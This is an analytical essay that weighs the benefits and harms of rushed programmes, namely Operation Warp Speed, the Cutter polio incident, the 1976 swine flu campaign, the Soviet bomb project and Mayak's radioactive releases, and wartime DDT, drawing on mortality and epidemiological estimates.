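Most of these figures measure the value of having vaccines at all, though they are often cited as evidence for Warp Speed. D'Souza and Snyder credit vaccines funded by the programme with saving 140,000 Americans, which is Gupta and colleagues' estimate for the entire vaccination campaign. The programme itself would account for all 140,000 only if, without it, nobody would have been vaccinated before May 2021.

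There almost certainly would have been some COVID-19 vaccines without Warp Speed. Pfizer took no development money from the programme, and its German partner BioNTech had support from the German government. The American order of July 2020 promised payment only for doses of an authorised vaccine. Britain started using the Pfizer vaccine on December 8, six days before the United States. Researchers had also already spent decades studying mRNA and years studying related coronaviruses. The epidemic sped up the trials too, because they could report results only after enough volunteers had fallen ill, which happened quickly in the autumn of 2020.

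Moderna depended much more on the American government, which helped design its vaccine and paid for its trials. Without Warp Speed, the first vaccine would probably have arrived at about the same time, but with far fewer doses in the following months. Vilches and colleagues modeled a similar scenario, in which vaccination ran at half the actual daily rate.

| What the estimate values | Comparison | American lives by mid-2021 |
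|---|---|---|
| The vaccines | No vaccination | 241,000 |
| Having them sooner | A start 30 or 90 days earlier | 53,000 or 130,000 |
| The programme, very roughly | Half the daily rate of vaccination | 77,000 |

The last row only approximates a country without Warp Speed, because Pfizer might have expanded faster with less competition for materials, or more slowly without a guaranteed buyer.

Operation Warp Speed was worth its cost even if it brought mass vaccination forward by only a day or two, so the verdict doesn't depend on a precise estimate of the time saved. Benjamin and colleagues value an American life at about $10.5 million. At that value, saving about 1,700 people would justify the full $18 billion, and in Więcek and colleagues' results for the United States, starting vaccination one day earlier saved about that many. This explains some of the enthusiasm for copying the programme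 elsewhere, including in AI, but the result depends on thousands of people dying each day during the work. D'Souza and Snyder themselves doubt that a steady problem such as Alzheimer's disease would justify spending so much with so few checks.

### The Cutter incident

Two earlier American vaccine campaigns also moved fast and are remembered as failures. On April 12, 1955, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had worked in a huge trial. The government hoped to protect children before polio's summer season, so it licensed the vaccine the same day, after a committee had deliberated for about two and a half hours.

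Salk's vaccine contained poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. At Cutter Laboratories in California, clumps of cell debris shielded some of the virus from the formaldehyde, and the company's safety tests used samples too small to detect the remaining live virus reliably. About 120,000 children received doses from batches that contained live virus. The virus paralysed 51 of them and killed five. It also spread to their families and neighbours, paralysing another 113 people and killing five more.

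During the trial, manufacturers had to make 11 safe batches in a row before anyone used their vaccine. In its haste, the government dropped this rule for the licensed product and did not ask companies to report failed batches. About a third of Cutter's batches had failed. Officials could have read those records in days. Instead, in May they had to suspend vaccination nationwide while they inspected factories and tightened the tests.

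Dropping the rule therefore did harm and brought almost no benefit. The wider rush is easier to defend, because every summer without a vaccine meant thousands of paralysed children. The United States had about 58,000 polio cases in 1952 and fewer than 6,000 in 1957. A careful inspector could also have found the Cutter defect before any child received a dose, unlike clotting after a COVID-19 vaccine.

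### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. It seemed to be related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Vaccination began on October 1, although no outbreak had appeared anywhere else. The government stopped in mid-December, after about 45 million people had received the vaccine. The epidemic never came, but the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary, for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

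That is about 450 cases. Around 5% of patients died, which implies some 20 to 25 deaths. Few people would remember those deaths if the pandemic had arrived, so the campaign's reputation may reflect outcome bias. That is a reason to work out how the decision looked beforehand.

Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the next administration, reported that experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic had ranged from 2% to 20%. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had each killed about 100,000 Americans. If vaccinating early would have prevented a fifth of such a toll, or 20,000 deaths, then even a 2% chance of a pandemic meant an expected saving of 400 lives, far more than the side effect killed. No one knew about the side effect in advance, and trials with several thousand volunteers could not have detected a risk of one in 100,000, however long they lasted.

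However, critics had a better alternative than doing nothing, which was for the government to make the vaccine and store it until the virus appeared somewhere. Defenders replied that flu might spread across the country faster than clinics could distribute the doses. If waiting would have halved the benefit, saving 10,000 fewer lives, vaccinating at once was the better choice whenever the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.2%. The chance had certainly fallen between March and October, because the southern hemisphere had gone through a winter without the virus, but nobody can say whether it had fallen below that level.

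The decision to make the vaccine was sound, though it turned out unlucky. Starting vaccinations was also defensible on expected deaths, but officials made that decision badly. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised them for combining the two decisions in March and for not saying what evidence would make them reconsider. Ford's advisers never gave him a probability. A good forecast might have led to the same campaign, but the public would have known that it was insurance against an unlikely disaster, and trust in vaccines might have suffered less when no epidemic came.

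### How American officials changed their verdict

Warp Speed's outcome was largely known by the end of 2021, but official opinion of its vaccines shifted sharply in 2025. In May the FDA said it would want new placebo-controlled trials before approving COVID-19 vaccines for healthy people under 65. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., withdrew the recommendation that healthy children and pregnant women get the vaccines. In August his department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. On September 2 President Trump, whose first administration had created Warp Speed, publicly asked drug companies for data showing that its vaccines were safe and effective. In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine because it objected to the trial's design, then agreed to review it about a week later.

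Some new evidence supported narrower use. Ioannidis and colleagues assume that almost everyone in the world had caught the virus by October 2024, and a further dose does much less for a healthy young adult who is already partly immune. Several European countries had stopped recommending routine doses for such people before the United States did. In June 2025 the FDA also added new information to the mRNA vaccines' labels, including a rate of about 27 myocarditis cases per million doses in males aged 12 to 24 for the 2023–24 versions, and a study that found lasting changes on some patients' heart scans. These are reasons to change who gets a vaccine now, but they have little bearing on whether it was right to authorise one in December 2020, when few people were immune and thousands of Americans were dying every day.

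Kennedy justified the August cancellations by saying that mRNA vaccines don't protect effectively against upper respiratory infections. Protection against infection does fade within months, but protection against severe illness lasted better. The National Academy of Medicine's *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccines Under Operation Warp Speed*, written in response to Trump's request, cited a review of 50 studies in which the two mRNA vaccines were 84% to 86% effective at keeping adults out of hospital, falling to between 50% and 80% with time and new variants. The Academy overstated its case when it said that the programme's vaccines had saved millions of lives, because the global estimates it cited include vaccines unconnected to Warp Speed.

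Politics explains more of the change than evidence does. Kennedy had petitioned the FDA to revoke the vaccines' authorisations in May 2021, well before the 2025 studies. At a Senate hearing in September 2025, he agreed that Trump deserved a Nobel Prize for Warp Speed, a month after cancelling work on the technology behind its two main successes. The most sceptical major estimate, published in a journal in July 2025 and announced in Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*, still showed a major overall benefit.

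## Long-term health studies: the Soviet bomb and Mayak

The known serious side effects of the COVID-19 vaccines mostly appeared within weeks, but radiation can cause cancer decades after exposure. The Soviet Union rushed to build an atomic bomb in the late 1940s, and epidemiologists are still counting cancers among people who worked at its first plutonium plant or lived near it. Their studies measure harm far better than the records of most rushed programmes do, but assessing what the Soviet Union gained by having the bomb sooner requires separate evidence.

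### Four years to the first bomb

During the war the Soviet bomb project had only about a hundred scientists. It grew after Hiroshima, according to a working paper by Cochran and Norris for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. In August 1945 Stalin put his secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, in charge and demanded atomic weapons "in the shortest possible time". Beria already controlled the labour camps and the spies who had penetrated the American project.

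A reactor makes plutonium by converting a little of its uranium fuel. A chemical plant then dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium, leaving an intensely radioactive liquid. The Soviet Union built both at Mayak, a secret site in the southern Urals. *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia* (Cochran, Norris and Suokko, 1993) dates the first building work to November 1945, although the government decree to build came in April 1946. About 70,000 prisoners reportedly worked on the construction. The first reactor started in June 1948 and the separation plant at the end of that year. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949.

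### The river, the workers and the tanks

From 1949 Mayak released liquid waste into the Techa, a small river that supplied drinking water to many of the 28,000 people in 38 villages downstream. Nobody warned the villagers. In the summer of 1951 a survey found spots on the riverbank at Metlino, a village 7 km from the plant, where a person would have received today's annual radiation limit for a nuclear worker in about 25 minutes. That September the plant began putting the waste into nearby Lake Karachay, which was small and had no surface outlet.

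Nobody has environmental measurements from the plant's first three years, so estimates of the release depend partly on models. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* describes an older estimate of about 100 petabecquerels (2.7 million curies), with about 98% of it released in 1950 and 1951. That is about a twentieth of what the Chernobyl accident released, excluding noble gases. In 2012 Marina Degteva and colleagues used newly available plant documents to revise the total to 114 petabecquerels. They attributed about half of it to accidents in late July 1951 rather than to routine dumping.

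Workers wore film badges that recorded gamma radiation from the start, so managers could see who was receiving too much. They kept many of these people at work anyway. The number usually given for overexposed workers is 17,245 between 1948 and 1958. This is hard to square with Azizova, Grigoryeva and Hamada (2026), in *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system*, who studied everyone hired at the main plants and found only 12,297 people hired in those years. The larger figure may include builders, soldiers and support staff, or count some people more than once. High doses were certainly common. In 1951 the average worker received 0.25 gray of gamma radiation, about twelve times today's annual limit. (The gray measures the radiation energy that the body absorbs. A sudden dose of roughly 2.5 to 6.5 gray to the whole body kills half of those who receive it.)

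In 1953 Mayak opened a store of water-cooled steel tanks in a concrete trench. Cochran and colleagues describe how it failed. Some of the monitoring instruments broke, and the radiation was too strong for anyone to repair them. As liquid evaporated, the tanks rose and broke the seals on their pipes, which contaminated the cooling water. The plant could not clean that much water, so operators cooled the tanks only periodically. Cooling then failed completely in one unmonitored tank. Its contents dried out, heated to about 350°C and exploded on September 29, 1957, with the force of 70 to 100 tons of TNT. The explosion threw out about 20 million curies. Most fell close by, but about 2 million drifted away in a cloud and contaminated a long strip of countryside.

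The explosion is weaker evidence about haste than it may seem, because bad design and poor maintenance explain it better than the rush to build the first bomb does. It happened eight years after the first test, and the tanks were supposed to be safer than dumping the waste.

### Reconstructing a dose

The villagers wore no badges, so researchers have to work out their doses from traces. The most useful is strontium-90, which the body treats like calcium and stores in bones and teeth for decades. Shishkina, Napier and colleagues (2023), in *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies*, explain how the current system calculates doses for 48,036 people:

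1. It starts with the strontium that an adult in a reference village swallowed each year, estimated from measurements of people's bodies and teeth and of water and milk.
2. It adjusts this for the person's own village and age, and for any measurements of that person or their household.
3. It uses the estimated make-up of the waste to work out how much of the other radioactive substances the person swallowed.
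4. It converts these amounts into a dose for each organ and adds the radiation from contaminated ground, depending on where the person lived and how long they spent on the riverbank.

The system similarly calculates doses for people exposed to the 1957 cloud, using fallout and food. Because most of the inputs are uncertain, it repeats the whole calculation 1,500 times with different plausible values. The estimated bone marrow dose typically varies by a factor of about three in either direction. If the central estimate is 0.21 gray, which is about average, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true dose was between 0.07 and 0.62 gray.

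Some of these errors affect one person at a time, as when a villager drank less river water than the neighbours. Others are shared, like the bias of historians who all know how a war ended. If the system uses the wrong intake for a whole village, studying more villagers doesn't correct the error.

### Counting the cancers

A cohort study follows a fixed group of people for many years. The Mayak researchers mostly compare people within the group to see whether those with higher doses die of cancer more often than those of the same age and sex with lower doses. From this they calculate the excess relative risk, which is the proportional rise in the cancer death rate for each unit of dose.

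*Mortality and Cancer Incidence in the Techa River and 1957 Accident Cohorts* (Preston, 2024) combines villagers from along the river with those from the area that the 1957 cloud contaminated. *Lung cancer mortality risk in the South Urals Population Exposed to Radiation* (Mikryukova, 2025) uses a larger version of the same group and follows it to 2020. The main recent studies of workers are *Lung Cancer in the Mayak Workers Cohort* (Stram, Sokolnikov and colleagues, 2021) and the work on circulatory disease by Azizova and colleagues, which follows some workers to 2018.

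| Group and study | People | Deaths studied | Rise in death rate per gray (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers (Preston) | 47,950 | 3,783 from solid cancers | 60% (18% to 107%) |
| Villagers (Mikryukova) | 62,592 | 925 from lung cancer | 94% (1% to 219%) |
| Workers, gamma rays (Stram and colleagues) | About 26,000 | 930 from lung cancer | 19% (7% to 31%) |
| Male workers at age 60, plutonium (Stram and colleagues) | As above | As above | 350% (150% to 890%) |
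| Workers, gamma rays (Azizova and colleagues) | 22,377 | 6,019 from circulatory disease | 3% (−2% to 8%) |

Few villagers received close to a gray. Their average in Preston's study was 0.037 gray, which would raise the death rate from solid cancers by about 2%. That implies radiation caused roughly 80 of the 3,783 solid cancer deaths, with a statistical range of 25 to 145. An earlier study of the river villages alone, *Solid cancer mortality in the techa river cohort (1950-2007)* (2013), attributed about 50 of 2,303 deaths to radiation. These figures exclude leukaemia. Cochran and colleagues cite a study that found 37 leukaemia cases among the river villagers, when researchers would have expected 14 to 23.

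So the best estimate for villagers is probably around a hundred cancer deaths. This is far fewer than the size of the release might suggest, but the harm was very uneven. The 1,200 people of Metlino received an average of about 1.4 sieverts (for gamma rays, a sievert is roughly equal to a gray), dozens of times the average for the whole group.

Results for single cancers are much less stable. Mikryukova attributes 3.5% of lung cancer deaths (about 32 people) to radiation, but the lower end of the range is barely above zero. Silkin and Krestinina (2025), in *Radiogenic Risk of Lung Cancer Development*, looked at new lung cancer cases in the same population and found no significant effect. The two ranges overlap, so the studies don't strictly conflict. Smoking quadrupled the lung cancer death rate in Mikryukova's study, and small errors in the smoking records could hide a radiation effect this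 small or create a false one.

Evidence of harm to the next generation is weaker still. Zavyalov and Krestinina (2024), in *Риск смерти от злокачественных новообразований в Уральской когорте потомков облученного населения*, followed 31,154 children of exposed villagers and found no significant link overall between the parents' doses and deaths from solid cancer. They found links for lung cancer in sons and for children of fathers over 45, but the whole group had only 284 cancer deaths, and testing many subgroups often produces a few such links by chance.

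Plutonium did much clearer damage to the workers. *Effects of Occupational Exposures on Cancer Mortality in the Mayak Worker Cohort* (Preston 2024, slides) reports 22 deaths from liver cancer in about 330,000 person-years among workers with no plutonium dose. Workers with a liver dose above 10 gray had five such deaths in 61 person-years, a rate more than a thousand times higher. Differences in drinking or diet could not plausibly explain a gap that large.

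The size of the risk from smaller plutonium doses is much less certain, because monitoring for plutonium began only in the 1960s, after the worst exposures. Nearly half of the 93 liver cancer deaths were among exposed workers whose doses are unknown. Lung cancer risk estimates for men have also changed, from 4.7 per gray in 2004 to 7.4 in 2013 and 3.5 in 2021 (Sokolnikov and Preston, 2024, *30 Years of International Collaboration on Cancer Risk Estimation*). The 2021 drop came largely from a new system for estimating doses, which gave higher lung doses. A higher dose multiplied by a lower risk per gray can give the same number of deaths, so the drop does not mean that plutonium killed half as many people.

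Among the workers, only the extra deaths from gamma rays can be roughly estimated. At their average dose of about 0.35 gray, the risk estimates imply about 60 extra deaths from lung cancer and about 100 from solid cancers outside the lung, liver and bone. Plutonium must have added many more. Circulatory disease is so common that even a small rise in risk could matter. Azizova and colleagues found no clear overall effect, but the top of their range, an 8% rise per gray, would mean about 200 extra deaths.

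### People the studies leave out

All these counts are incomplete. The worker studies cover people the plant hired, so they exclude the prisoners who built it. Azizova and colleagues also left out 43 workers who had acute radiation sickness. That makes sense in a study of long-term exposure, but it removes some of the worst injuries from the total. A Russian privacy law ended the collection of data on workers who left the city after 2005. Counting deaths also leaves out other harm, such as the chronic radiation syndrome that doctors diagnosed in some villagers and the forced relocation of about 7,500 people from the upper river.

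The counting is not finished either. In the largest group of villagers, more than 12,000 people were still alive and under observation in 2017. The United States stopped funding the research after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl (2025), in *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals*, write that many of the results are still unpublished.

### What an earlier bomb was worth

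Even complete health studies could not show whether the bomb was worth having in 1949, because that depends on what Stalin wanted it for and what would have happened without it.

The standard account is *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) by the historian David Holloway. He argues that Stalin did not grasp the bomb's importance until Hiroshima, and then saw it as a threat to the position the Soviet Union had won in the war. Stalin feared that the United States would use its monopoly to extract concessions, and he wanted to deny it that advantage, though he did not expect an American attack soon.

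Many people who worked on the bomb thought that ending the American monopoly made their country safer. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, later a dissident, wrote that he had believed the work was essential to a balance of power. But the first test did little to create one. At the end of 1949 the United States had about 170 atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union had no bomber that could reach most American cities and return. Any early gain in security was therefore mostly political.

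The test also had drawbacks for Soviet security. In October 1949 a committee of scientists advised the American government not to rush to develop the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. President Truman overruled them in January 1950. The Soviet test five months earlier was a major reason, so it probably brought the American hydrogen bomb forward. Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb had already begun before the test. Cochran and Norris date the first proposal to 1946 and a special research group to June 1948. Having the atomic bomb may also have made Stalin bolder. When he approved North Korea's plan to invade the South in 1950, he reportedly listed the bomb among the reasons the Americans might stay out, but they intervened, and the war killed millions.

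The value of getting the bomb earlier also depends on how much earlier. The Berlin blockade, the most dangerous crisis of the US nuclear monopoly, ended in May 1949, and the Korean War began in June 1950. A three-month delay would have moved the Soviet test from August to November 1949, still between the two, and it's hard to identify anything important that would have changed. A two-year delay could have changed a great deal, for better or worse.

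### Where the time came from

Most of the time the Soviet Union saved came from espionage, not from exposing people to radiation. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was close to a copy. Holloway reports estimates that this saved one to two years. The Soviet Union's own design, lighter and more powerful, was ready for a test in September 1951, two years after the copy. Soviet scientists would probably have worked on their own design sooner without the American plans, so two years looks like an upper limit on the time saved.

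Uranium was another bottleneck. Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, complained to Beria in 1944 that the programme desperately needed it. In 1945 Soviet teams found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which Kurchatov later said had saved about a year.

At least one shortcut before the first test traded workers' health for time. In January 1949 the reactor had to stop because the aluminium tubes around its fuel were corroding. Discarding the fuel and loading new uranium would have been safer, but the country had no second load. According to the historian Zhores Medvedev, workers pulled out tens of thousands of irradiated pieces by hand so the plant could reuse them, and many received very high doses. The reactor restarted in March. Waiting for fresh uranium would probably have taken many months.

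| Source of time | Likely saving before the first test | Added radiation harm |
|---|---|---|
| American design, through espionage | One to two years | None |
| Captured German uranium | About a year | None |
| Reusing irradiated fuel by hand | Probably many months | Very high doses to workers |
| Dumping waste in the Techa | Between nothing and a few months | Villagers' doses, nearly all after the test |

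These savings overlap, so they can't be added together. The last row needs more explanation, because defenders of the programme have often treated the dumping as unavoidable.

### Did Mayak have to use the river?

The best argument that putting waste in the river was necessary is that the bomb test depended on the plutonium supply. Mayak did not have enough plutonium for one device until the summer of 1949, so any delay at the separation plant would have delayed the test by about as much. If nobody had thought about storage until the plant was ready to run, building tanks first might have delayed the test by one to two years. The Soviet Union took about that long to build the tanks it later used, if work on them began when it stopped putting waste in the river in 1951.

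But builders had been at the site for about three years before the separation plant started, and they could have built the tanks alongside it. The Americans did this at Hanford, their wartime plutonium plant in Washington state. They built 64 underground tanks there in 1943 and 1944, while the reactors and separation plants were going up, and the most radioactive liquid went into tanks from the beginning. The United States took about 31 months to get from its first working reactor to its first bomb test, compared with 32 for the Soviet Union, which put its waste in the river.

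The comparison is not entirely fair. The Soviet Union was poorer, and the war had wrecked much of its industry, so steel and concrete for tanks would have had to be taken from other uses. But the Soviets already knew that the bomb would work and how to build one. A reasonable guess is that planning for tanks from the start would have delayed the first test by a few months at most.

Hanford had safety problems too. An official study estimated that it released about 740,000 curies of iodine-131 into the air, mostly by 1947. Much of this escaped because operators took a shortcut and processed fuel before its short-lived iodine had decayed. Reactor cooling water carried radioactivity into the Columbia River, the plant poured its less radioactive waste into the ground, and the government later listed 67 of its older tanks as known or suspected leakers. But the Columbia is far bigger than the Techa,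 and nobody downstream received doses like those in Metlino. Workers also received much lower doses. *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality* gives an average of 0.017 gray for American nuclear workers at all sites, compared with 0.43 gray in the Mayak study by Azizova and colleagues.

Tanks could not have held all the waste. By the usual estimate, about 76 million cubic metres of liquid went into the Techa by 1956, most of it only weakly radioactive. The priority was the small volume that carried most of the radioactivity. Sending that to Lake Karachay from the start, in 1949, would have spared the river villages most of their exposure with almost no delay. It would have needed pipes or channels but no tanks, and plutonium production did not stop when the plant switched to the lake in 1951. The lake was still a bad solution. In 1967 it partly dried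 out, and wind spread its dust over an area where about 41,000 people lived.

Supplying clean drinking water would have cost even less. Shishkina and colleagues report that swallowed radioactivity accounts for about 84% of the bone marrow dose, and that people took in 95% of their strontium between 1950 and 1953. The authorities banned the use of river water in Metlino in August 1951 and dug wells in the other villages in 1953 and 1954. Digging the wells in 1949 would have taken a tiny share of Mayak's workforce. Officials may have waited to preserve secrecy, since people would have realized from new wells and warnings that something was wrong with the river. But secrecy is a poor excuse, because officials could have invented another reason for the wells.

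Officials may not have foreseen how much radioactivity would settle in the riverbed near the villages, so the first releases are easier to excuse than the failure to measure them for more than two years. The dumping saved little time at best. Leaving people to drink from the river seems to have harmed them for no benefit, whatever one thinks of the bomb.

The timing of the releases is even harder to reconcile with the claim of necessity. If about 98% of the radioactivity entered the river in 1950 and 1951, almost none of the releases that exposed the villagers could have helped to produce the first bomb, tested in 1949. A defender could reply that one bomb is not a deterrent and that the Soviet Union needed more bombs quickly. That is a fair argument for running the plant hard after 1949, but not for dumping waste in the river, since the plant soon managed without it. It also doesn't justify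 later practice, because Mayak was still adding radioactive waste to Lake Karachay in 1992, two years after it stopped making plutonium for weapons.

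## Delayed ecological evidence: wartime DDT

Allied armies adopted the insecticide DDT in 1943 against the lice and mosquitoes that spread typhus and malaria. More than twenty years later, biologists discovered that it made birds of prey lay eggs with shells too thin to survive. This was some of DDT's worst damage, and nobody had been looking for it. Managers at Mayak, by contrast, knew from the start that radiation could injure people, even though the cancers came decades later.

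There were at least two decisions to use DDT, though people tend to judge them as one. Commanders used it in war zones before anyone had studied its wider effects, and in 1945 the American government let companies sell it to farmers and householders.

### Why the armies wanted it

Insects were a serious military problem. In the Pacific, malaria put American soldiers out of action eight times as fast as the Japanese did, according to *War and Nature* (Russell, 2001). The Allies' best insecticide was pyrethrum, made from chrysanthemum flowers, and before the war most of it came from Japan.

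Clarke and Brown (2022), in *Pyrethrum and the Second World War*, show that the Allies still had pyrethrum, a natural insecticide, between losing the Japanese crop and getting DDT, contrary to the usual account that they were defenceless. Kenya was exporting 1,691 tons of pyrethrum flowers a year by 1938, and British officials came to think that the real problem was how much American farmers used. Early in 1943 one official estimated that American civilians would use 2,679 tons, more than all the forces of the British Commonwealth needed. Late that year, the United States agreed to cut civilian use.

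The Swiss company Geigy had offered DDT to the Allies in 1942, and officials first saw it as a way to stretch the pyrethrum supply. DDT was slower than pyrethrum, which paralysed insects almost at once, and not necessarily deadlier, but it went on killing for weeks. One dusting protected a person from lice for 16 days, and a treated shirt worked for 84 days. This was a great advantage with refugees, who might never return for a second treatment, and with soldiers on the move.

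### What the wartime tests covered

American agencies tested DDT's toxicity in 1943 and 1944, and *DDT* (Cottam and Higgins, 1946) lists many of the results. Researchers fed DDT to several animal species, examined their organs, measured how much passed through the skin and tested the dangers of breathing sprays and dusts. They mainly wanted to know whether soldiers and civilians could use it safely.

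Conis (2016), in *DDT Disbelievers*, traces these methods to factory medicine, where the aim was to find the dose a worker could tolerate without lasting injury. They were poorly suited to detecting subtle or rare effects, but they did show that DDT was poisonous. In August 1944, *Time* reported that small doses gave laboratory animals shivers and paralysis and that the poison seemed to build up in the body.

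That year, government biologists also fed DDT to young quail for 53 days. Every bird died if its food contained 0.05% or more, and some died even at 0.005%. The biologists counted deaths but did not count eggs or chicks.

People also knew that DDT persisted, since that was the main reason to use it, but nobody studied where it went afterwards. DDT dissolves in fat but hardly at all in water, so animals store it faster than they get rid of it. A fish that eats many contaminated insects collects the DDT from all of them, and a bird that eats many such fish collects still more. Researchers could not have discovered this buildup by feeding measured doses to one species at a time.

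### The Naples epidemic

DDT's reputation began with typhus in Naples. Infected soldiers and prisoners brought the disease to the city in 1943, and it spread through a bombed prison and then crowded air-raid shelters. Soper, Davis and colleagues, who ran the delousing, counted 2,020 cases and 429 deaths in and around the city between July 1943 and May 1944 (*Typhus Fever in Italy, 1943-1945, and Its Control with Louse Powder*, 1947). From December 15 their teams blew powder up people's sleeves and down their collars, and by the end of May they had done so three million times. Newspapers reported that DDT had stopped the epidemic, and the chemist who discovered that it killed insects won a Nobel Prize in 1948.

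The delousing team gave DDT much less credit. Most of the early powder was MYL, an older product based on pyrethrum. The Army immediately supplied 20,000 two-ounce tins, enough for 50,000 dustings at the campaign's usual rate of 20 people per pound. That was nearly as many dustings as the teams had carried out by January 2. Soper and colleagues wrote that "to this insecticide must go the credit for the early results". They could not tell how much of each powder the whole campaign used, so DDT may have played a larger part later.

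It is also unclear how much either powder did to turn the epidemic.

| Week ending | People in Naples who fell ill | Dustings that week |
|---|---|---|
| December 26 | 224 | 8,864 |
| January 2 | 189 | 38,491 |
| January 9 | 137 | 228,174 |
| January 16 | 143 | 435,721 |
| January 23 | 117 | 353,870 |
| January 30 | 64 | 217,398 |

The worst week of the epidemic ended on December 26. Typhus takes 10 to 12 days to make a person ill, so that week's patients had caught it between about December 8 and 16, when dusting had only just begun. Infections seem to have started falling the following week, when the teams had treated only a few thousand people in a city of up to a million. These dates are rough, since 45 patients said they had fallen ill on New Year's Day. The teams also went first to the homes of known patients, where the powder would do the most good. Even so, it is hard to believe that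 dusting turned the epidemic around within days. It may have done more to end the epidemic, because cases halved in late January, about two weeks after mass dusting reached full speed.

Soper and colleagues made a better case with Fuorigrotta, a district of 11,000 people where dusting began on December 20. The number of undeclared cases there had been growing by 17.2% a day. At that rate there would have been 368 by January 9, but there were only 17. They admitted that this did not prove dusting was wholly responsible. Their count excluded patients who had been isolated or dusted, so efficient searching would have lowered it even if the powder had been useless. Epidemics also rarely keep growing at their early rate, which weakens the comparison with 368. A mass dusting station that opened on January 7 did not speed the decline.

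Other measures deserve part of the credit. Teams traced patients' contacts, and hospitals admitted 91% of the civilian patients. Clarke and Brown report that detailed accounts by Allied doctors often emphasized this search for cases most, and that pyrethrum powder had already helped a great deal before DDT was used. Bailey argues in *Ends and Means* (2022) that the press, the military and commercial interests all had reasons to prefer a simple story about a new chemical.

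How much the campaign achieved also depends on how bad the epidemic would have become without it. Bailey calculates that at most 0.27% of the city's people caught typhus, which helps to explain why Italian histories of wartime Naples barely mention it. The low toll may mean that the campaign prevented a disaster, or that no disaster was coming. Typhus had killed huge numbers of people in earlier wars, so the Allies were right not to wait. But popular accounts assume that the campaign prevented the worst epidemic imaginable, and they give DDT all the credit.

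Starting earlier could have saved the Allies more time than using a newer chemical. Their teams had tested MYL in Egyptian villages early in 1943, and the National Library of Medicine's *World War II* says that disputes between Allied authorities repeatedly delayed the work in Naples. If dusting had begun in October, when about a dozen people or fewer were falling ill each week, it might have prevented most of the cases without any untested product.

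None of this makes the use of DDT in Naples a mistake. Pyrethrum was scarce, and the team saw no signs of poisoning from the DDT. Nobody seems to have tracked the health of the people they dusted over the following decades, as researchers did with the Mayak workers, so late harm can't be ruled out. But a few doses of dry powder, which passes through skin poorly, were a small risk compared with typhus, which killed about a fifth of the people who caught it.

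### The warnings of 1945 and 1946

In the summer of 1945 the War Production Board, which controlled scarce materials, allowed companies to sell surplus DDT to civilians. Its announcement warned people not to upset the balance of nature. On August 22, a week after Japan's surrender, the Fish and Wildlife Service (1945) gave a more detailed warning. It said the wartime need had been so urgent that effects on other organisms "had to be overlooked". Scientists had learned mostly from single sprayings and knew little about repeated ones. The agency thought unrestricted use might do more damage than good, because DDT also killed the natural enemies of pests.

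Cottam and Higgins published the evidence the next year. In a Pennsylvania forest sprayed with five pounds of DDT an acre, the bird population fell from 1.6 pairs an acre to 0.5 birds an acre. Two pounds an acre had no measurable effect on birds in a Maryland forest. Fish were much more sensitive. Half a pound an acre killed about 100,000 small fish along a New Jersey beach. Cottam and Higgins advised using no more than a fifth of a pound an acre where fish might be at risk. Even that may have been too much, since one pond sprayed with a tenth of a pound an acre lost 43% of its fish.

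Two of their experiments looked for harms similar to those discovered later and found none. In one, researchers sprayed 17 nests containing eggs and left 17 others unsprayed, and the eggs hatched equally well. But the shells had formed before the spraying, so the test could not have detected any effect on how a bird makes them. In the other, sunfish ate their fill of sprayed flies for several days and none died. That was far too short to show what happens when a predator eats contaminated food for years.

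In the report's most important passage, Cottam and Higgins predicted that the worst damage to wildlife might happen on farmland, because about 80% of American game birds depended on it and spraying there would probably be heavy and widespread. They called research on farm use the most pressing need, but farmers were using DDT before that research had been done.

Warnings about DDT were public, but praise was more common. According to American Heritage, one clipping service collected nearly 21,000 press items about DDT in 18 months of 1944 and 1945, and most were enthusiastic. Conis describes two sisters in rural Georgia, Dottie Colson and Mamie Plyler, who blamed drifting insecticide for sick children, dead chicks and lost bees. The state's head of industrial hygiene told colleagues that the illnesses were imaginary, while asking manufacturers and other health departments for safety data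 he did not have. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Chlorinated Hydrocarbons (Organochlorines)* notes that the US Department of Agriculture praised DDT for its "safety to wildlife" as late as 1952.

### The late evidence

The first sign of trouble with DDT was insect resistance. A few insects in any population can survive DDT, and spraying leaves them to breed. Resistant houseflies appeared within two years of the war's end, and resistant malaria mosquitoes by the early 1950s.

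In the late 1960s, British biologists studying peregrine falcons compared eggshells in museums and private collections and found that the shells had suddenly become thinner in the late 1940s. The older eggs provided an unplanned baseline that let researchers measure a change that had begun twenty years earlier.

Laboratory work then explained how DDT thins eggshells. Animals turn much of the DDT they absorb into a related chemical called DDE. When a bird forms an eggshell, an enzyme pumps calcium from its blood into the gland around the egg. DDE blocks this enzyme, so the shell gets too little calcium and often breaks before the egg can hatch. The US Environmental Protection Agency's review *DDT* (1975) reports that less than one part per million of DDE in a bird's food was enough to thin its shells. Bald eagles, peregrine falcons and brown pelicans declined so far that they needed legal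 protection.

The EPA banned nearly all remaining farm use of DDT in the United States from the end of 1972. By then American use had fallen from about 80 million pounds in 1959 to under 12 million. EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975) lists insect resistance, better alternatives, public concern and earlier restrictions among the reasons. Ospreys near Long Island were soon raising more young as their DDE levels fell.

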